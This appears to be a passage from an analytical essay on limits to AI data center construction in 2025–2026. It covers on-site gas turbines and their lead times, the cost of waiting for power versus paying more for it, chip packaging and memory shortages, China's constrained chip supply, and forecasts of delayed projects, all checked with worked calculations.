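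Small plants also produce more expensive electricity. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) estimates that electricity from aeroderivative gas plants of 10 to 20 MW in eastern Colorado would cost 25 to 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. Electricity from the largest gas plants modeled there, at about 300 MW, would cost about 15 cents less per kilowatt-hour.

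*A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (Ghosh, Mohammed and Sadi, 2026) also gives a lead time of 18 to 24 months for aeroderivative turbines, nearly all of it spent waiting for the factory to deliver. A 30 MW Mitsubishi unit can be ready to run within a day of reaching the site, and a larger model takes about a month.

Developers have several other options:

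- Piston engines burn gas in cylinders, as a truck engine burns diesel, and supply 5 to 18 MW each. Ghosh and colleagues suggest mixing them with turbines, for example six turbines of 38 MW and 20 engines for a total of 340 MW.
- Fuel cells make electricity from gas through a chemical reaction, without burning it. Oracle plans to use them at Project Jupiter, a 2.5 GW Stargate campus in New Mexico.
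- Rented trailer units got both of xAI's Memphis clusters running. The founder of Cleanview told Latitude Media that the first of these led every data center company to ask its contractors how they could go faster.
- Second-hand plants are rarer. According to Epoch AI, xAI has bought a gas plant overseas and taken it apart to import it.

The lead times below come from Ghosh and colleagues, except those for combined-cycle turbines (Epoch AI) and solar (Newkirk and colleagues).

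| Equipment or service | Lead time |
|---|---|
| Battery system | 9–15 months |
| Aeroderivative turbine | 18–24 months |
| Off-grid solar with batteries | about 24 months |
| Large combined-cycle turbine | 36–48 months (as of December 2025) |
| Main substation transformer | 36–52 months |
| Grid connection | 48–60 months |

Small turbines let a developer avoid waiting for a transformer or a grid connection. Ghosh and colleagues propose building in three stages. For about the first two years, small turbines and batteries feed the buildings at medium voltage, which requires no large transformer. The transformer is added in the third year and the grid connection in the fourth or fifth, after which some of the turbines stay as backup.

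### Why builders would pay more

Epoch AI's December 2025 essay argues that people overrate the power shortage. American electricity supply barely grew for decades, and the essay concludes that this was because Americans didn't need much more power, not because the country can't build power plants, as many people believe. Electricity prices, adjusted for inflation, were also flat for about 20 years, and they should have risen if supply had been failing to meet demand.

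The next step is about cost. Epoch AI estimates that the chips in a leading data center cost roughly ten times as much as its power. The ratio is easy to check for a gigawatt of IT power, using Epoch AI's figure of $26 billion for servers and networking, a five-year life, a PUE of 1.3, 70% average use and an ordinary industrial rate of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour:

Hardware: $26 billion ÷ 5 = $5.2 billion a year

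Electricity: 1 GW × 1.3 × 0.7 × 8,760 hours × $0.06 = $0.48 billion a year

The hardware costs about 11 times as much as the electricity, and would still cost more than three times as much if the price of electricity tripled. A company that can afford the chips can therefore afford to pay several times the usual price to get power sooner. Epoch AI expects this spending to bring in generators that are available sooner and to lead manufacturers to expand. It concludes that power shortages will add "months — but not years" to construction times.

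*Thoughts on the AI buildout*, an essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and a researcher from the AI Futures Project, estimates that power generation makes up only about 7% of a data center's cost. Turbine makers hesitate to build factories because they expanded in the early 2000s and nearly went bankrupt when demand collapsed. But if AI companies paid $200 billion for 100 GW of turbines that would normally cost $100 billion, the extra $100 billion would cover 20 years of the manufacturers' capital spending at current rates.

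Part of this has now happened. ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026) reports that GE Vernova expects its average price per kilowatt to be almost 50% higher in 2026 than in 2025. Its output targets for 2026 and 2028 are still the ones Epoch AI listed in December 2025, but it now plans to reach 30 GW in 2030. So far, higher prices have led only to this planned increase of 6 GW a year.

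The argument's main weakness is that companies can't all move up the queue by paying more if the factories are already full. In the short run, higher prices mostly determine who gets the turbines. AI companies should benefit, because they can outbid a utility in Vietnam or Brazil. Epoch AI also notes that AI companies could buy orders from other customers. The argument therefore weakens as AI's share of the turbine market grows.

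Crosier and colleagues give another reason why high prices may not bring enough supply. Each new power plant lowers the price that all the others receive, so an investor who owns several may stop building while demand is still rising. This applies to companies that sell electricity on the open market, and much less to a data center that buys turbines for its own use. Their model of the Texas market also supports Epoch AI's argument about affordability. Even with no new supply for ten years, the average wholesale price only doubles, from 3 to 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, because ordinary customers cut their consumption first. This result depends on how sensitive to price the model assumes each group is, but data centers could easily pay 6 cents.

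### Checking the sums for gas, solar and flexible demand

Epoch AI assumes that American AI data centers will need 100 GW of power by 2030, which it considers an aggressive case, and looks for ways to supply that much.

For gas, it adds up the production plans of GE Vernova and Siemens Energy and gets more than 200 GW by 2030. The addition is right. On current targets, including GE Vernova's newer one of 30 GW in 2030, the two would make about 257 GW from 2026 through 2030. But they sell most of it outside the United States. The only available guide is the American share of each company's revenue, about 40% for GE Vernova and 20% for Siemens Energy. Grid planners also count on only about 80% of gas capacity at times of peak demand:

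GE Vernova: 123 GW × 0.4 = 49 GW

Siemens Energy: 134 GW × 0.2 = 27 GW

Dependable American capacity: (49 + 27) × 0.8 = 61 GW

Epoch AI acknowledges that the amount of this capacity that would go to AI is the least certain number in its essay. GE Vernova had described the share of its orders related to data centers as small, while Siemens Energy's share was 65% for its most recent orders. Two later figures for GE Vernova fall in between. Particle News, an aggregator, reported in autumn 2025 that the largest cloud companies accounted for about a third of GE Vernova's paid reservations. A year later, ServerNews reported that data center operators made up 20% of the company's gas customers, though that counts buyers and not gigawatts. Shares of 20 to 65% would give AI between 12 and 40 GW. Mitsubishi and smaller manufacturers would add to this, and AI companies could raise their share by outbidding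 other buyers.

The solar estimate has a similar problem. Epoch AI assumes that the United States keeps installing 40 GW of panels a year, for 200 GW in five years, and divides by five because the sun doesn't always shine. AI would get all of the resulting 40 GW only if every new solar farm served a data center. Off-grid solar also takes a lot of land. Reinhardt (2025), in *AI Data Centers Need Pioneers to Deliver Scalable Power via Offgrid AI*, describes a design for a 500 MW data center with almost 20 square miles of panels, nearly the area of Manhattan. Reinhardt supports the idea but knew of no data center running this way in 2025.

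Flexible demand is the largest substitute. Data centers that cut their use at peak times, as xAI promised TVA it would, can run on capacity that sits idle for the rest of the year. Epoch AI cites a Duke University study which found that the American grid could take 76 GW of new data centers if they cut their annual consumption by 0.25%, with the cuts spread over about 85 hours. Google has agreed to such cuts in Indiana and Tennessee. But nobody has tried this at anything like 76 GW, and Epoch AI suspects that the estimate is too optimistic.

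| Source | Epoch AI's figure | Amount AI could plausibly get |
|---|---|---|
| Gas (two manufacturers) | over 200 GW | 12–40 GW |
| Solar | 40 GW | well under 40 GW |
| Flexible demand | 76 GW | up to 76 GW, untested at this scale |

Gas and solar together therefore fall short of 100 GW unless AI data centers get most of the new American supply, and flexible demand has to make up the difference. The essay's conclusion is more likely to hold for its more ordinary range of 30 to 80 GW, particularly since perhaps 15 GW was already running at the end of 2025.

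The claim that power delays last months has been roughly right for whole sites so far, but some parts of those sites face longer waits. At Meta's Prometheus site, missing gas plants account for about ten months of the delay in reaching a gigawatt, and six finished data center tents must wait almost two years for their gas plants.

### What the speed-to-power study found

Newkirk and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley, estimated the cost of waiting for power. They modeled a site with 100,000 H100 chips, which needs about 131 MW at its peak, in 4,317 locations across the continental United States. They calculated the hourly load at each location from measurements of AI training and the local climate, then designed four power supplies: a grid connection, an off-grid gas plant with diesel backup, and two versions of off-grid solar with batteries. One solar version converts the power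 to alternating current, which the grid uses. The other is 18% cheaper on average because it keeps the power as direct current (DC), which the panels produce and the chips use. The off-grid designs had to carry the full load for at least 99% of the year.

They compare the options by a speed-adjusted cost:

Adjusted cost per kWh = (cost of building and running the supply + value of computing lost before it starts) ÷ energy delivered

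They discount all of these amounts to the present at 7% a year. The value of lost computing is the number of chips times the hours of waiting times $2.40, the going rent for an H100. For one month:

100,000 × 730 hours × $2.40 = $175 million

By comparison, DC solar in West Texas costs 27 cents per kilowatt-hour, several times the usual grid price. At that rate, the site's electricity would cost only about $20 million a month.

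The results depend heavily on how long each supply takes to build. The study allows 24 months for solar and between 2.5 and 5 years for the grid, depending on the state. For gas it assumes 36 months for the turbine to arrive, after which the last 30% of a 40-month construction job remains:

36 + 0.3 × 40 = 48 months

The grid is usually cheapest on construction and running costs alone. When the cost of lost computing is included, DC solar is cheapest in 85% of locations and the grid in the other 15%. If gas power becomes available in three years instead of four, solar is cheapest in about 55% of locations, gas in 35% and the grid in 9%.

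The finding that speed matters more than the price of electricity looks solid. In the median location, DC solar beats the grid as long as an hour of chip time is worth at least $1.61, well below the rent. The finding that solar is the best choice is much less secure, because the assumed gas timeline is too long for the turbines developers are actually using. At Abilene, Crusoe ordered the first turbines in December 2024, and the plant looked complete about 15 months later. Shortening the gas timeline by one year was enough to make gas the best choice on a third of the map, and for large sites gas is cheaper than solar in most places before lost computing is counted. The 24 months for solar is an estimate for a kind of site that nobody had built when Reinhardt looked. It assumes that developers can easily find the land and that suppliers can deliver the DC equipment, some of which is not yet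 on the market.

The $2.40 figure probably also overstates the cost of delay, because it counts lost rent rather than lost profit. A company that knows its power will be late can also postpone buying chips or install them elsewhere.

### A month's delay against the price of speed

Suppose a developer with a gigawatt of IT power can either install small turbines now or wait for a large combined-cycle plant. The 15-cent gap that Newkirk and colleagues found in Colorado is a deliberately harsh estimate of the premium, because a gigawatt site would use larger units than a 10 MW plant does. With the same PUE and average use as before, the site consumes about 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year:

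Premium: 8 billion × $0.15 = $1.2 billion a year

The cost of a month's delay depends on how one values idle chips. A low estimate is the $430 million or so that the hardware loses in value as it ages. A high one counts all the rent the chips could have earned, at 1.39 kilowatts per H100:

(1,000,000 kW ÷ 1.39 kW) × 730 hours × $2.40 = $1.26 billion

If the developer pays the premium for five years, it comes to $6 billion. To justify that, the small turbines have to save 14 months on the low estimate, or about 5 on the high one. On the lead times above, they save 12 to 30 months, so they are worth the money in nearly every case. If a grid connection replaces them after two years, the premium is $2.4 billion, and saving six months is enough even on the low estimate.

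The argument fails when the extra wait for grid power is short. By the same numbers, a developer who would have to wait only three more months for the grid would lose money by installing small turbines and running them for five years.

### Problems at off-grid sites in 2026

Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* collects the evidence against this approach. According to Cleanview, developers plan to generate their own power at 59 data centers with about 90 GW of capacity, but the risk analysis firm Occam Edge counts only 12 projects, with 10.6 GW, where on-site power is the main supply. The 90 GW figure is therefore a poor measure of how many developers intend to do without the grid.

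The most serious setback was at Project Jupiter, where New Mexico's top land official rejected the gas pipeline for 2.5 GW of fuel cells. Axios reports that the rejection could contribute to a delay of years. Fuel cells avoid the queue for turbines, but like turbines and piston engines they need a gas supply, which a developer can't secure by paying more for generators.

The reliability problems have been smaller. The gas turbines at a small off-grid data center in Virginia went offline for 24 hours, and the site ran on diesel generators while smoke from Canadian wildfires was already polluting the air. Neighbors complained of burning lungs and noise, and a local official called for new laws on generators. Axios also mentions the outages at Abilene, which it attributes to both power and cooling equipment.

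A day without power matters little for training a model, which can pause and resume. Twenty-four hours is 0.3% of a year, and Newkirk and colleagues, who modeled training, found that raising availability from 99% to 99.9% was not worth the cost at any location. Customers who use a model to answer questions in real time would tolerate an outage less. The episode in Virginia mattered more to the neighbors, and so to the next developer who needs a permit there.

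Financing is harder to judge. Occam Edge's founder, Christian Okoye, argues that investors know too little about the reliability of off-grid sites and might decline to fund them. S&P lowered Oracle's credit rating to one step above junk because of its total data center spending, and on-site power is only part of that. The energy investor Jigar Shah calls off-grid power "a flimsy way to deploy AI" and expects much of the planned capacity will never be built. His prediction can't yet be scored because it has no date or quantity.

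### Load swings

Off-grid generators also have to handle the load swings that led xAI to install batteries at Colossus 1. Ghosh and colleagues describe dips of a few milliseconds, pauses of up to several seconds when the network has a problem, and a steep fall when a long job ends.

Turbines can't follow these changes. A gas turbine can change its output by 10 to 15% a minute, according to the same paper, or roughly 2 MW a second for a gigawatt of turbines. If the load suddenly falls by several hundred megawatts, the turbines speed up, and safety systems may shut them down. Smaller swings can also damage a turbine if they repeat at close to its shaft's natural frequency, because the shaft then twists back and forth and the metal wears out. Piston engines can go from no load to full load in under a minute, which is much faster but still far too slow for swings of a few milliseconds.

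The remedies work at different points between the chips and the generator. Software can schedule work more evenly. Settings on the chips can limit how fast their power rises and falls, and can keep it above a minimum, though maintaining that minimum wastes some electricity. Batteries, which respond in about a tenth of a second, can absorb much of the remaining variation, as xAI's do in Memphis, and small batteries or capacitors in the racks can handle the fastest spikes. In a simulation by Ghosh and colleagues, a site with gas generators and batteries ran reliably without the grid.

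None of this seems likely to stop a project. Batteries have a shorter lead time than the turbines they protect. Newkirk and colleagues estimate that running the entire computing load through equipment that fully isolates it from the power supply would add about 6% to the cost of energy for an off-grid solar site.

### Whether the substitutes are scarce too

In 2025 Reinhardt warned that small gas turbines might also have supply problems, though less severe than those of large ones. Demand has grown a great deal since. In the second quarter of 2026 GE Vernova took orders for 61 aeroderivative turbines and 52 large ones, according to Turbomachinery Magazine (2026). At 30 to 60 MW each, the 61 aeroderivative turbines total 1.8 to 3.7 GW, enough for one to three sites with as much generation as xAI had at Southaven in May. In August, Turbomachinery Magazine reported a record quarter at Baker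 Hughes, which makes smaller turbines.

The rental market looks even tighter. xAI already accounted for two thirds of the order book at Solaris, its main supplier, and Axios reports that Elon Musk has since bought a mobile turbine company. Newkirk and colleagues expect continued building to eventually use up both the rental turbines and the grid's spare capacity.

Published lead times for small gas turbines have not lengthened. Ghosh and colleagues, writing before May 2026, give 18 to 24 months for aeroderivative turbines, the same range Epoch AI gave for small turbines in December 2025. The record orders came after both estimates, so lead times may now be longer. A developer starting in late 2026 should probably allow two years or more for new small turbines, whereas xAI got rented ones within weeks in 2024.

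## Chip packaging, memory and China's chip supply

Data centers need chips as well as power, and three shortages in the chip supply chain have led to further objections. In an AI chip, a logic die does the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it hold the data. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the leading AI chips, joins the two on a thin piece of silicon wiring, using a packaging process it calls CoWoS. Packaging was too slow in 2023, memory ran short in 2026, and American law has kept China from buying the best packaging or memory.

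### The packaging shortage of 2023

On TSMC's *Q2 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2023), held that July, chief executive C. C. Wei described the first shortage. He said that the company could make enough dies but found it very hard to meet all the demand for CoWoS packaging. He expected the shortage to ease toward the end of 2024, after TSMC had doubled its capacity. In September, chairman Mark Liu attributed the shortage to a sudden tripling of demand and expected capacity to catch up in a year and a half, around March 2025, according to TrendForce's *CoWoS Production Shortage, TSMC Expects Capacity Will Catch Up in 1.5 Years* (2023).

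TrendForce's *Facing CoWoS Shortage, TSMC's Taichung Plant Joins Capacity Support* (2023) put capacity at 150,000 to 300,000 units a year, more than 20% below demand. The units are probably wafers, the silicon discs chipmakers work on, since the monthly equivalent of 12,500 to 25,000 fits the later figures from TrendForce and from AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026).

| Year | CoWoS capacity (wafers a month) |
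|---|---|
| 2023 | about 17,500–20,000 (half the 2024 figure) |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
| 2025 | 80,000 (planned) |
| End of 2026 | 130,000 (estimated) |

Wei and Liu were right about how fast TSMC could expand. If capacity in 2023 covered 80% of demand, customers wanted 22,000 to 25,000 wafers a month, and by the end of 2024 TSMC could package about 1.6 times that many. But demand had grown faster. TrendForce reported that TSMC moved its target for balancing supply and demand to 2025 or 2026, and TSMC then missed that target too. On TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said packaging was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth." Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that packaging was still short in September.

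A critic who predicted in 2023 that the shortage would last for years would therefore have been right, and TSMC wrong. But the same critic would have been badly wrong to conclude that the supply of AI chips would grow slowly. A shortage can persist however fast supply grows, and capacity grew about sevenfold in three years but still fell short of demand.

TSMC underestimated that growth as well. In July 2023 AI processors made up about 6% of its revenue, and it forecast a share in the low teens within five years. It reports AI as part of a broader category, high-performance computing (HPC):

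HPC revenue, second quarter of 2023: 44% × $15.7 billion = $6.9 billion

HPC revenue, second quarter of 2026: 66% × $40.2 billion = $26.5 billion

About $6 billion of the 2023 figure was unrelated to AI. Even if that part has since doubled to $12 billion, AI now brings in $14.5 billion a quarter, or 36% of TSMC's revenue. That share is nearly three times the one forecast, and TSMC reached it two years before the forecast date.

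Packaging could grow this fast because it is one of the easier steps to copy. The equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive, according to *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026), while Wei says that a new generation of logic chips takes five to seven years to develop and bring to high volume. Packaging also costs less. TSMC plans to spend $60 to $64 billion on new capacity in 2026, and only 10 to 20% of that goes to packaging, testing and a few smaller items combined. Other companies can do some of the work too, and AsiaAI.FYI reports that Nvidia and the cloud companies have turned to Amkor and UMC. Wei welcomed a rival packaging technology from Intel because TSMC can sell more dies if other companies package some of them.

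As packaging expanded, the dies themselves became scarce. In November 2025 Wei estimated that TSMC's advanced factories could make only about a third of what its major customers planned to use, Tom's Hardware reported. That estimate depends on what customers say they need. In July 2026 Wei told analysts that every customer gives him an honest number but that "all the truth together is not a truth." TSMC now checks the progress of its customers' data centers, down to the racks, to make sure its chips will not sit in storage.

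### The memory shortage of 2026

HBM consists of stacked dies of DRAM, the working memory in every phone, computer and server. Three companies, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, make about 92% of the world's DRAM, according to USC's *DRAM Deficit*. A gigabyte of HBM takes up more of a wafer than a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, so a company that makes more HBM has less capacity for everything else. New factories take more than three years, according to analysts quoted in 박 (2026), *AI가 바꾼 공식…"메모리 공급난, 몇 분기로 안 끝난다"*. Memory makers therefore can't expand as quickly as TSMC did with packaging.

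Warnings of a memory shortage began in late 2025. Bloomberg's *Tech Firms From Dell to HP Warn of Memory Chip Squeeze* (2025) reported that Dell and HP had told investors to expect shortages and that Lenovo had started stockpiling. A week later, Reuters' *The AI frenzy is driving a memory chip supply crisis* (2025) reported that many economists and executives worried the shortage could delay hundreds of billions of dollars of digital infrastructure. One of them, the technology adviser Sanchit Vir Gogia, argued that suppliers could not physically deliver what AI companies planned to build. Neither warning named a date or an amount of computing capacity, so they can be tested only by whether AI construction visibly slowed.

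The memory shortage turned out worse than almost anyone had forecast. In November 2025 Counterpoint Research expected memory prices to rise 50% by the middle of 2026. They rose 80 to 90% in the first quarter of 2026 alone, according to USC. In February Gartner (2026) forecast a rise of 130% by December. By August the costs of DRAM and flash storage had risen more than 300% in a year, according to IDC's *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (2026). These figures cover slightly different products, but the differences are far too small to explain the gap between the forecasts and the actual increases.

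SK Hynix has also pushed back its forecast for the end of the shortage. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the company expected the shortage to last through late 2027. By October 2026 the company was saying it would last until 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). IDC expects supply to stabilize in 2028. One reason to prefer IDC's date is that memory makers benefit when customers expect a long shortage and sign long contracts.

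### Who went without

Phone buyers bore much of the cost. IDC expects smartphone shipments to fall 16.7% in 2026, the steepest drop on record and twice what Gartner forecast in February. Its figures for the market's value and the average price give the number of phones:

2026: $613 billion ÷ $581 = 1.06 billion phones

2025: 1.06 billion ÷ (1 − 0.167) = 1.27 billion phones

The shortfall is therefore about 210 million phones, most of them cheap. Shipments of phones under $100 fell almost 60% in the second quarter. IDC expects full-year shipments to fall 24% for Android phones but only 1.3% for iPhones. In February, Gartner also expected PC shipments to fall 10.4%.

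AI construction kept growing. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that spending on AI data centers, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7%. Expensive memory inflates that figure, so physical measures are a better guide to growth. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, compared with 4.5 million sold in 2025, and the newer chips are much more powerful. Colossus 2 roughly quadrupled its IT power in the first half of the year. In July Wei told analysts that rising component prices were hurting price-sensitive consumer markets while AI demand remained "extremely robust."

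This happened because AI companies could outbid the other buyers. As with gas turbines, higher prices mainly decided who got the limited supply. A company making a $90 phone can't absorb a fourfold rise in the cost of memory, and its customers won't pay much more for the phone. A cloud company can absorb the increase, for the same reason that it can pay several times the usual price for electricity. The pattern among phones supports this explanation, since the cheapest phones lost the most and the iPhone lost almost nothing.

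The missing phones didn't free enough memory to supply the AI industry, though. If each would have had 4 GB of DRAM and each Nvidia chip carries 288 GB, then:

Missing phones: 210 million × 4 GB = 0.8 billion GB

Nvidia's 2026 chips: 5.9 million × 288 GB = 1.7 billion GB

Because HBM also takes more wafer space per gigabyte, the phones account for less than half of what Nvidia alone needs. The rest has to come from new production, PCs and other electronics.

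AI companies may be getting close to the limit of how much memory they can secure by outbidding other buyers. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia, which has the largest HBM allocation in the world, is downgrading the memory in next year's flagship chip because of cost and limited supply. Memory shortages may also have caused unreported delays at individual sites. One finished building at Abilene reportedly had hardly any computing equipment in the spring of 2026, and late memory could be part of the reason. The shortage seems to have made AI computing more expensive and perhaps somewhat scarcer, but there is no sign yet of the large delays that Reuters' sources feared.

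A fall in demand could end the shortage before new factories do. Jim Handy, who runs the research firm Objective Analysis, thinks memory prices could return to 2024 levels if cloud companies cut their AI spending (Lee, 2026, *AI spending binge puts Samsung, SK at risk of memory price collapse*). Shares in Samsung and SK Hynix had fallen by about a third in the three months before Handy spoke. Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, also points to the risk of later overcapacity.

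### China: power without chips

Unlike Memphis and Abilene, China has abundant electricity but limited access to chips. American export controls restrict sales to China of advanced AI chips, HBM and the machines that make them. The Council on Foreign Relations argued that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, could hardly close the gap with Nvidia, because even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei with less than half of Nvidia's output.

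That estimate looks exaggerated. Huawei made 653,000 Ascend 910C chips in 2025, according to SemiAnalysis, and each is worth about 0.76 H100-equivalents. A hundred times that output is about 50 million H100-equivalents. For CFR to be right, Nvidia would have to make more than 100 million in 2027, a level Epoch AI expects it to approach only in 2028. But CFR was right that the gap is very large. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026.

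In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, written for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. They excluded the northern zone because its roofs had too few cooling towers for AI chips. They judged that three of the four remaining buildings were running, based on signs such as vapor above the towers and colored streaks where fans were turning. From Huawei's sales over time, they estimated that these three buildings hold about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older chips.

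Horinger's total is about 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of the 1.1 million at Colossus 2. The 90% confidence interval is 36,000 to 141,000, or 3 to 13% of Colossus 2. Epoch AI raised its estimate for Colossus 2 later in November, which lowered the 7% figure to between 5 and 6%. Horinger is one of the largest AI sites in China, although Cottier and Bye think two others may match or slightly exceed it.

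Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the running buildings at 170 MW of IT power, which makes it possible to split the original gap into two parts:

IT power: 946 MW ÷ 170 MW = 5.6

H100-equivalents per MW: 1,175 ÷ 476 = 2.5

Total gap: 5.6 × 2.5 = 14

Horinger is therefore smaller, and its chips also do less computing per megawatt. China could make up for this inefficiency by using more electricity if it had enough chips. Matching Colossus 2 as it stood in June would take about 2.3 GW of IT power and 1.46 million Ascend 910Cs. Huawei had sold 907,000 of them to all its customers by the end of March 2026. Huawei's estimated 2026 production across all models is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, which is still less than Colossus 2's computing capacity in June.

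Horinger may also have more building capacity than chips to fill it. The four buildings have enough cooling for 286 MW, but Epoch AI expects them to use only 216 MW once all four are running, because it assumes that about a quarter of the racks are empty. That assumption comes from a reported figure for the whole Horinger development area, so it is weak evidence about Huawei's own halls.

### Why money did not buy a substitute

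Chinese companies have money and are eager to spend it. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei put off selling its AI systems abroad because it could not meet demand at home. *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (TechNode, 2026) reports that the AI company plans a site with at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips. Those 160,000 chips are half of all the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. They would provide about 78,000 H100-equivalents, roughly what Horinger has now, at the performance Epoch AI assumes for a planned building there.

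The controls also cover chipmaking equipment, so building more factories doesn't solve the problem. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's logic dies, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto wafers. With older machines, it fits about half as many transistors into the same area as TSMC does, and SemiAnalysis reports that many of its large dies are defective. Epoch AI doubts that China will have its own advanced machines before 2030.

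Memory is the tighter limit for now. Before the United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in December 2024, Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks, enough for one to two million Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. It expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips this year, of which only about 240,000 would use Chinese HBM. Half would use a slower kind of memory, and the rest would depend on the stockpile or smuggling.

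Chinese companies have found partial workarounds. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about an eighth of the world's AI computing capacity, far more than Huawei's output alone would suggest. Much of it comes from renting chips in foreign data centers, and some from legal purchases and smuggling. Renting helps a Chinese company train a model, but it does not put chips in a data center in Inner Mongolia. The chip supply objection has therefore held up better for data centers in China than for Chinese AI as a whole.

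### The same shortage for two buyers

HBM was scarce for both Nvidia and Huawei in 2026. Nvidia could buy from all three major manufacturers, and Epoch AI assumes that it took 52% of the world's output. It responded to the shortage by paying more, which passed the shortage on to phone makers, and by trimming the specifications of a future chip. Huawei could not legally buy from any of the three, so it could not outbid other buyers and had to design half of its 2026 chips around slower memory.

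AI companies didn't need to take packaging capacity from other buyers, because TSMC could add more within a year or two. Outbidding other buyers for memory works faster, but it can only yield as much as those buyers still have. As AI companies' share of the memory market grows, they can take less from phone makers each year, so the memory objection could become stronger even if the shortage gets no worse.

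Legal limits are harder to overcome by spending money than either of the other two limits, but a government can lift them very quickly. CFR calculated that if the United States allowed China to buy three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more computing capacity than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has about the same computing capacity as an H100, so the sale would provide more capacity than three years of Huawei's output at the 2026 rate.

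## Late projects and grid connections in 2025 and 2026

Outside China, builders in 2026 often had more trouble finishing and powering their sites than getting chips. Sightline Climate, which tracks energy and infrastructure projects, published an estimate of how many projects were late in February, and SynMax, which monitors construction sites by satellite, published one in April. Both found that a large share of the data centers promised for 2026 would probably miss their dates. These findings are the best evidence critics of fast AI forecasts have that their objections held up.

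### Sightline's count of announced projects

Sightline Climate (2026) tracks 777 data centers of more than 50 MW announced since 2024, totaling 190 GW. About 140 of them, with at least 16 GW, were due in 2026. In February, only about 5 GW of that capacity was under construction. The other 11 GW had reached no milestone beyond the announcement, although construction usually takes 12 to 18 months. Sightline concluded that 30 to 50% of the capacity due in 2026 was unlikely to come online that year. This measure counts a project as late only if it misses the calendar year, so it excludes delays within the year, such as from March to November.

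The forecast implies that the following amount would open in 2026:

16 GW × (0.5 to 0.7) = 8 to 11 GW

That is more than the 5 GW under construction, so at least 3 GW would have to come from projects that had shown no sign of work ten months before the deadline. Either Sightline expected some projects to be built very quickly, or some of the "announced" projects were further along than its database showed.

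Sightline's forecast for 2026 was close to what it found for 2025, when 26% of the capacity due was late and developers pushed back the dates of another 10% of projects. Olivia Wang, an analyst at Sightline, told Latitude Media that 2026 would probably be harder, because developers had planned the 2025 projects before demand surged and equipment and workers ran short. Few developers publish enough for outsiders to check whether projects are on schedule, but QTS does. About a quarter of the nearly 5 GW it has announced since January 2024 was still under construction in February, although QTS had committed to having that part online by the end of 2025.

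Later coverage made the finding sound worse than it was. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) traces the cancellation story to an April 1 Bloomberg article that used Sightline's US figures. Futurism gives these as 12 GW due in 2026, with a third under construction. Within days, other outlets reported that half of the year's data centers had been canceled. According to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays*, Sightline had counted nine canceled projects and thought 2026 was on track to beat 2025's record for new capacity.

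In July the energy intelligence firm Currence estimated that 30 to 50% of the data center capacity planned for 2026 would be late (reported in Patrizio 2026, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*). Currence's figures for projects, announced capacity and construction are the same as Sightline's from February, so they aren't independent evidence.

### SynMax's satellite check

According to PYMNTS's *Permitting Hurdles and Labor Shortages Threaten AI Data Center Timelines*, the Financial Times reported on April 16 that the analytics group SynMax had found almost 40% of American AI data center projects at risk of falling behind schedule. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* defines falling behind as missing the deadline by more than three months. SynMax looks for milestones such as cleared land and foundations, then checks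 them against permits, company statements and interviews. SynMax's June report, *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* (2026), takes its deadlines from companies' guidance to investors or from dates tracked by its partner firm IIR Energy.

Two of the sites, both in Texas, belong to Stargate. The 1.4 GW campus in Shackelford County will have ten buildings and was due in the second half of 2026. In early April, crews had cleared six plots and were visibly building on only one. SynMax thought one building could be ready by the end of the year but considered 2027 more realistic. At the 1.2 GW site in Milam County, only one building was under construction.

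All the companies denied that they were late. OpenAI said its program was on schedule, and Oracle said the same of each site it was developing for OpenAI. SB Energy said Milam would be one of the fastest data centers of its kind. Oracle's denial deserves little weight, because Oracle had also denied any delay at Abilene shortly before the completion date there moved. But the companies and SynMax may be using different schedules, since SynMax measures against the public dates that investors hear, and a private contract can set later ones.

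### What had come online by late 2026

Nobody can fully score these forecasts until the year is over, and they start from very different totals. The table adds two national forecasts by SynMax, from *Paper GWs vs. Real Progress*, which includes a chart from January, and *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), from April.

| Forecast | Promised for 2026 | Thought likely | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
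| SynMax, January (United States) | 22.6 GW | at most 18.6 GW | at least 18% |
| Sightline Climate, February (world) | 16 GW | 8–11 GW | 30–50% |
| SynMax, April (United States) | over 30 GW | about 10 GW | about two thirds |

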